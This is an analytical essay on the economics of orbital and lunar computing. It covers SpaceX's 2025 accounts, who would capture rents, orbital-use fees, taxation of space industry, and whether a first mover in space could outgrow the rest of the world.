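Commercial satellites, launches, human spaceflight and servicing in orbit brought in $17.6 billion, or about 3% of commercial revenue. Most of the rest came from phones, apps and television.

Other estimates differ, probably because they vary in which phones and apps they include. *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a range of $550 billion to $600 billion. Novaspace's *Global Space Economy Reaches $626 Billion, Marking a New Phase of Growth* (2026) gives $626 billion for the space economy and $236 billion for a much narrower "space market".

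Lunar business earned $364 million, about a two-thousandth of the total. This figure is too high, because Space Foundation added up the revenue of three companies that build lunar landers, and one of them, Firefly, also sells rockets.

Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, and Mehak Sarang distinguished in 2021 between a space-for-Earth economy, which serves customers on Earth, and a space-for-space economy, which serves customers in space. They estimated that the space-for-Earth economy earned 95% of the space sector's revenue in 2019. Orbital computing would add to that share. A lunar factory that sold panels to a satellite company would be part of the space-for-space economy, but it would still depend on the customers on Earth who pay for the computing.

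### Equipment goes up and answers come down

The table shows what would move if a lunar factory supplied most of a 120-kilowatt satellite in deep space. It uses the same example satellite as before, without batteries.

| What moves | Route | Amount per satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, coolant, engines and sensors | Earth to the Moon | About 1 tonne, once |
| Panels, radiators and frame | Moon to deep space, with the imported parts inside | About 3.3 tonnes, once |
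| AI models | Earth to the satellite | Roughly a terabyte for a large model |
| Answers | Satellite to customers on Earth | About 15 terabytes a year |
| Payment | Customers to the owner, both on Earth | About $900,000 a year |

The payment figure assumes that orbital computing sells for what computing costs on Earth, which Forethought puts at $37.60 per watt over five years. At that price, a million satellites would earn about $900 billion a year, more than the whole space economy earns now. The price would probably fall if SpaceX added that much supply.

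Orbital computing sends data to Earth rather than goods, so it avoids the main problem with most ideas for space industry, the cost of bringing the product home. A kilogram of aluminium sells for a few dollars on Earth, so nobody would fetch it from the Moon. But the same kilogram can help earn money on Earth as part of a computing satellite's radiator.

An orbital computer can also serve customers in many countries without moving goods between them. A satellite can answer a request from Brazil and then one from Japan, while a cargo ship has to travel from port to port. Distance only delays the answers, so operators could still sell computing near the Moon for jobs that take minutes or hours. Governments also can't stop the answers at a port to inspect or tax them.

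The disadvantage is that computing done in orbit is no more useful to customers than the same computing done on the ground. A company selling it competes with every data centre on Earth, so it can't charge more just because its computers are in space, whereas a company that brought back a rare metal might be the only one selling it.

### Who would collect the rents

Rent is income from controlling something scarce. As long as companies can keep building data centres on Earth, the rent from being in orbit can't exceed the difference between the cost of computing on Earth and in orbit. In the most favourable case worked out earlier, computing costs $34.40 per watt over five years in orbit and $37.60 on Earth. For a million satellites, the difference of $3.20 per watt comes to about $77 billion a year. Launch companies, satellite operators and holders of orbits and radio frequencies would compete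 for shares of it.

Chip makers are in a better position, because chips and servers account for $25.60 of the cost per watt both in orbit and on Earth. If a quarter of that were profit, the profit would be $6.40 per watt, twice the entire rent from being in orbit. This gives SpaceX a strong reason to make its own chips.

A launch company with no real competitor could take most of the orbital rent. A rival with satellites as light and cheap as in the favourable case could pay up to about $385 per kilogram for launch before it would do better on Earth. SpaceX could therefore charge about four times the $93 per kilogram that Forethought expects with reused stages and still find buyers.

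Companies already earn rent from orbits and radio frequencies. SpaceX is using part of the money from its share sale to pay EchoStar, another satellite company, for frequencies, according to Fortune (2026). But it didn't have to bid for Starmind's orbits, because American law forbids the FCC to auction orbits or frequencies for global satellite communications. Whoever gets a licence therefore keeps the rent.

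On the Moon, rent would come from sunlight. A machine that runs 70% of the time produces 1.75 times as much as one that runs 40% of the time. If panels sold for just enough to keep factories in darker places open, the owner of a sunny ridge could keep 43% of its revenue as rent.

Companies that own AI models earn rent only while their models are better than their competitors', wherever the computers are. This could still be the largest rent of all. SpaceX puts the total market it could serve at $28.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*. Selling computing capacity from a million satellites would bring in about 3% of that, so the estimate only makes sense if SpaceX sells much more than computing capacity.

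All these figures hold only if builders on Earth can expand. If permits or power shortages raised the price of computing by 20%, the rent from being in orbit would more than triple, from $3.20 to $10.70 per watt. SpaceX would therefore profit from laws that make it harder to build data centres on the ground, although it owns some itself.

### SpaceX's accounts and who controls it

SpaceX states in its share filing that it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. In 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in the American government's main launch programme. It also flew all five American crew and cargo missions to the space station. Yet selling launches is a small part of its business, as its results for 2025 show (in billions of dollars):

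| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

SpaceX's Space segment would have made a profit without the $3 billion it spent on developing Starship. Even so, the company earns far more by using its cheap launches for Starlink than by selling them. Starlink satellites made up 3,174 of the 4,492 spacecraft that reached space in 2025, according to Space Foundation. The OECD reports that one operator, which must be SpaceX, has about 60% of all active satellites.

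Starlink is also the best evidence that the model can work, since it too launches equipment into orbit and sells data on Earth. But Starlink mostly competes with poor connections in remote places, while Starmind would compete with data centres that already work well.

The AI segment lost more in 2025 than Starlink earned. Its capital spending rose to $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, three-fourths of the company's total. Its revenue has grown quickly since then, mostly from renting out computers on the ground, which shows that customers want computing but not that they need it from orbit.

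SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Before the sale, Fortune reported that more than three quarters of the expected proceeds were already committed to debts and EchoStar's frequencies, leaving less than $18 billion for AI. That would cover about seven months of the AI segment's capital spending at the first quarter's rate. A lunar factory would have to compete for money with data centres that earn income now.

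Musk can decide that competition himself. He holds about 82.4% of the votes, enough to elect or remove a majority of the board. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. An ordinary board might cancel a lunar factory after several years of losses. Musk could keep it going, and other shareholders couldn't stop him if the project was a mistake.

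### Four ways to organise the industry

One integrated company can build the rocket, the satellites and the factory together, even though none of them would be profitable without the others. If the businesses were separate, a maker of lunar panels and a satellite company would each have to hope that the other appeared. SpaceX faced a similar problem when it had more launch capacity than customers, and solved it by creating Starlink.

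The main weakness is that governments come to depend on such a company. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares the power this gives the company to that of the chartered trading companies. It argues that states hesitate to regulate a national champion they need, and that reform usually comes only after a damaging crisis. The British East India Company fits this pattern, since Parliament first regulated it seriously in 1773, when the company needed a rescue loan. The FCC may have shown similar hesitation when it approved Starmind before accepting a disposal plan for most of the satellites, although it has eased its rules for other operators too.

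**Competing firms that share infrastructure** would pass more of the gains on to customers. Several companies could make panels on the Moon and launch them with the same mass driver, just as competing airlines share an airport. No company would have to pay for its own track, landing pad or power grid.

This only works if whoever runs the shared parts treats everyone fairly. The Space Review argues that power in space will come from control of everyday operations, such as routing signals, authorising docking and allocating bandwidth. The owner of the only mass driver could delay a rival's panels without refusing to launch them. Launch already creates a similar dependence. For example, Google's test satellite flew on a SpaceX rocket. By mid-2026, Amazon had launched just over 300 of the 1,600 satellites its licence required by then, and it needed a waiver from the FCC. Regulators could require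 equal prices, but they would struggle to prove that a delay was deliberate.

**State-led building** has the best record so far. Governments built GPS and its foreign counterparts and let everyone use the signals for free. Services and devices that rely on these signals brought in $383.5 billion in 2025, about 56% of the space economy. No company could have collected most of that revenue, so probably none would have built the satellites.

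Governments are less suited to building the computers. Replacing a fifth of Starmind's chips and servers each year would cost about $610 billion, more than four times the combined space spending of the governments Space Foundation counts. Governments also cancel projects, as NASA did with OSAM-1. A state might do better to build the lunar power lines, landing pads and mass driver, and let companies pay for everything else.

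It would probably build them for its own side, though. The Belfer Center's *New space race* points out that the first country to reach the lunar south pole can gain influence over later access and resources. The United States and China might therefore each build a mass driver when one would be enough.

**A commons with fees** would leave orbits open to everyone but charge operators the yearly fee for collision risk discussed earlier. *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) estimates what this system could be worth. Without the fee, each operator keeps launching satellites as long as they make a profit and ignores most of the risk they add for everyone else. This leads to too many satellites and collisions, just as open fishing grounds end up with too many boats.

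The model combines data on debris and collision risk with the industry's revenues and costs. It compares open access with a yearly fee set so that operators launch the number of satellites that maximises the industry's long-run value. The fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020, or 0.7% of a satellite's 2015 profit, and rises by roughly 14% a year to $235,000 in 2040. With the fee, the industry's long-run value is about $3 trillion, compared with $600 billion under open access. When the team varied the model's settings, the fee increased this value 4.2-fold to 6.5-fold in 95% of cases.

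Removing debris helps much less. Even removing half of all debris every year for free would recover at most 9.5% of the lost value, because safer orbits attract more satellites until the risk is back where it was. In the worst case, removal adds about 3% to the loss.

Rao and colleagues also prefer a yearly fee to a one-time launch charge. A yearly fee gives owners a reason to bring down old satellites, whereas a launch charge keeps newcomers out and encourages existing operators to stay. This difference matters a great deal if one operator already has most of the satellites.

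The figures don't apply directly to Starmind, because the data end in 2017, before SpaceX began to launch Starlink in bulk. The team calls its results order-of-magnitude estimates. An operator with a million satellites would bear much of the collision risk itself, because its satellites would mostly endanger each other. A fair fee would cover only the risk to others. But the team warns that such an operator might deliberately increase its competitors' risk.

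The system's main weakness is that countries have to agree on the fee, because operators would move to any country that charged less. Each country could collect the fee from its own companies and keep the money, which fits its duty to supervise them under the Outer Space Treaty. Eight Pacific island states have made a similar system work for tuna by agreeing on a minimum price for fishing days. However, no country has the control over an orbit that these states have over their fishing waters.

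### Wages, taxes and a share of the gains

Orbital computing would employ few people directly. A lunar industry with 100,000 robots might need only 5,000 operators, while the American space sector had 373,000 private-sector jobs in 2023, according to the OECD. Orbital computing would affect wages through the work the computers do for customers on Earth.

The economist Robin Hanson modelled how machine intelligence affects wages in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, as long as machines do only some jobs, they make people's work in the other jobs more valuable, so wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computers get cheaper, and people would then need income from property or from the state. This argument doesn't depend on where the computers are. In the favourable case, orbit makes computing only about 9% cheaper, which would hardly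 change wages. Orbital computing would matter much more if data centres ran out of room on Earth but not in orbit.

Falling wages would also reduce tax revenue. Rich countries get about half of theirs from personal income tax and social security contributions, so they would have to tax profits, rents or consumption more heavily.

A fast-growing industry may have little profit to tax. SpaceX made an operating loss in 2025, yet its shares were worth about $2.2 trillion at the end of their first trading day, and Musk became the world's first trillionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). Most countries tax gains in share value only when the owner sells. A lunar factory that put all its output into new robots would have no sales, so it could grow a thousandfold without owing tax on profits.

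Countries would also receive very different amounts of tax revenue. American law generally treats an American company's income from space as earned in the United States. If SpaceX sold an answer to a customer in Kenya, the United States could tax the profit, but Kenya could probably tax only the sale.

Governments could share the gains in at least three ways:

- **Charging for orbits and lunar sites.** In the favourable case, even a charge that took all the rent from a million satellites would raise only $77 billion a year, or about $9 for each person on Earth. A higher charge would push the computers back to the ground.
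- **Taking shares in the company** in return for licences. The public would then benefit from growth even if the company never reported a profit. It would need voting rights or guaranteed dividends, though, or the majority owner could postpone payments indefinitely.
- **Taking part of the computing itself.** If the licence reserved 5% of a million satellites for public use, governments would get 6 gigawatts, more than all American AI data centres used in 2024. The company couldn't avoid this by shifting profits abroad.

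The largest gains would probably go to chip makers and owners of AI models. Governments can tax them on Earth without new space law.

### An industry that sells mainly to itself

If each answer took 1,000 joules, a million satellites could produce about ten trillion answers a day, or more than 1,200 for every person on Earth. People couldn't read that many, so most of the output would go to other software, such as programs that write code or run simulations. This would still be an ordinary economy if somebody wanted the final result. SpaceX, for example, already acts as its own supplier when it launches Starlink satellites, and about 10 million subscribers pay for the internet service they provide.

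Suppose a lunar industry uses its computers to design robots and its robots to build computers, and sends nothing to Earth. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, raises the possibility of "an intelligent, machine-based economy in space" that could rapidly transform the solar system. If different companies owned the mines and the smelters, this lunar industry would have prices, contracts and trade. Official statistics might show it growing rapidly, because they count new equipment as output.

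Orbital computing would create an economy in that it would allocate scarce resources, but nobody would consume anything. It would be valuable to people only for what they might take out of it later. The owners, including shareholders, would have a claim on those future goods, and everyone else would have none unless they could tax the industry. Nobody knows whether the machines themselves could be better or worse off, but if they could, the economy's value would also depend on how it affected them.

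The owners would also have a reason to keep waiting before taking money out. If the industry doubles every year, postponing a payment by a year makes it twice as large. Even if the owners value money a year from now 10% less than money today, by this calculation they always gain by waiting. They would take out large amounts only when growth slowed or when they feared losing control. A government that wanted its citizens to benefit earlier would have to require regular payments from the start.

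### Whether the first owner could outgrow everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If AI and robots do all the work, their output can be used to build more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger, so a small lead would keep widening.

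One objection is that the other countries can trade with each other and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need more than half of the world's output to begin with. Another, which Forethought finds the most convincing, is that followers can copy technology instead of inventing it. Forethought expects most of the new factories to be outside the United States even if American AI is ahead, because most existing factories and workers are elsewhere.

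A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* answers that copying will get harder once AI systems do the research, because a laboratory with no human staff has nobody for spies to recruit. That is plausible for research, but anyone who bought a robot could still take it apart to copy the design.

Space matters to this argument because its resources are unclaimed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would be far richer than all the others. Forethought isn't sure that the leader could take more than its share of the world economy. But even a country that took only its share could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the resources in space before the others caught up, which would leave them nothing to expand into.

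That permanent share depends on how fast the industry grows, because a late starter falls further behind when growth is fast. Suppose two countries land identical seed factories two years apart and expand at the same rate until the good land runs out. If industry doubles every year, the first country is four times as large as the second and ends up with 80% of the land. If it doubles every five years, the first country gets only 57%.

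A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that space makes much difference. The reader argues that technology that could build a self-replicating industry in space could presumably build one on Earth too, so the contest might be over before anyone reached the Moon. This is a good objection for the early years, since Earth has workshops, chips and technicians. It weakens once land, heat or regulation limits growth on Earth.

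Space may also offer advantages that Earth cannot. In a podcast summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. The country could use that lead to take the best orbits, gain experience sooner and perhaps stop others from following. Its rivals could respond by jamming or hacking its satellites, or by attacking its launch sites.

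Slower growth in equipment would make it much harder for a single company to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with sole access to the best AI and $1 trillion of equipment, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would overtake everyone else within nine months if its equipment doubled every month, but would need almost nine years if it doubled every year, which would give competitors and governments time to react. Forethought called this scenario plausible but unlikely, but later raised its estimate of the likelihood because AI might speed up growth more than it had assumed.

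SpaceX isn't close to this position. It spent $20.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, it has strong competitors in AI, and any lunar factory it built would need chips from Earth for a long time. The American government could stop those shipments, though less easily if the Pentagon and NASA had no way to reach orbit without SpaceX.

Countries could agree to limit each other's shares before any of them takes the lead. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property in space. For example, a treaty could cap each country's share of the sunlit land near the lunar poles at 30%. A two-year head start would then bring earlier income but not permanent control of most of the land. The leading country has the least reason to sign, so the treaty would be easier to negotiate while the United States and China both still think they might come second.
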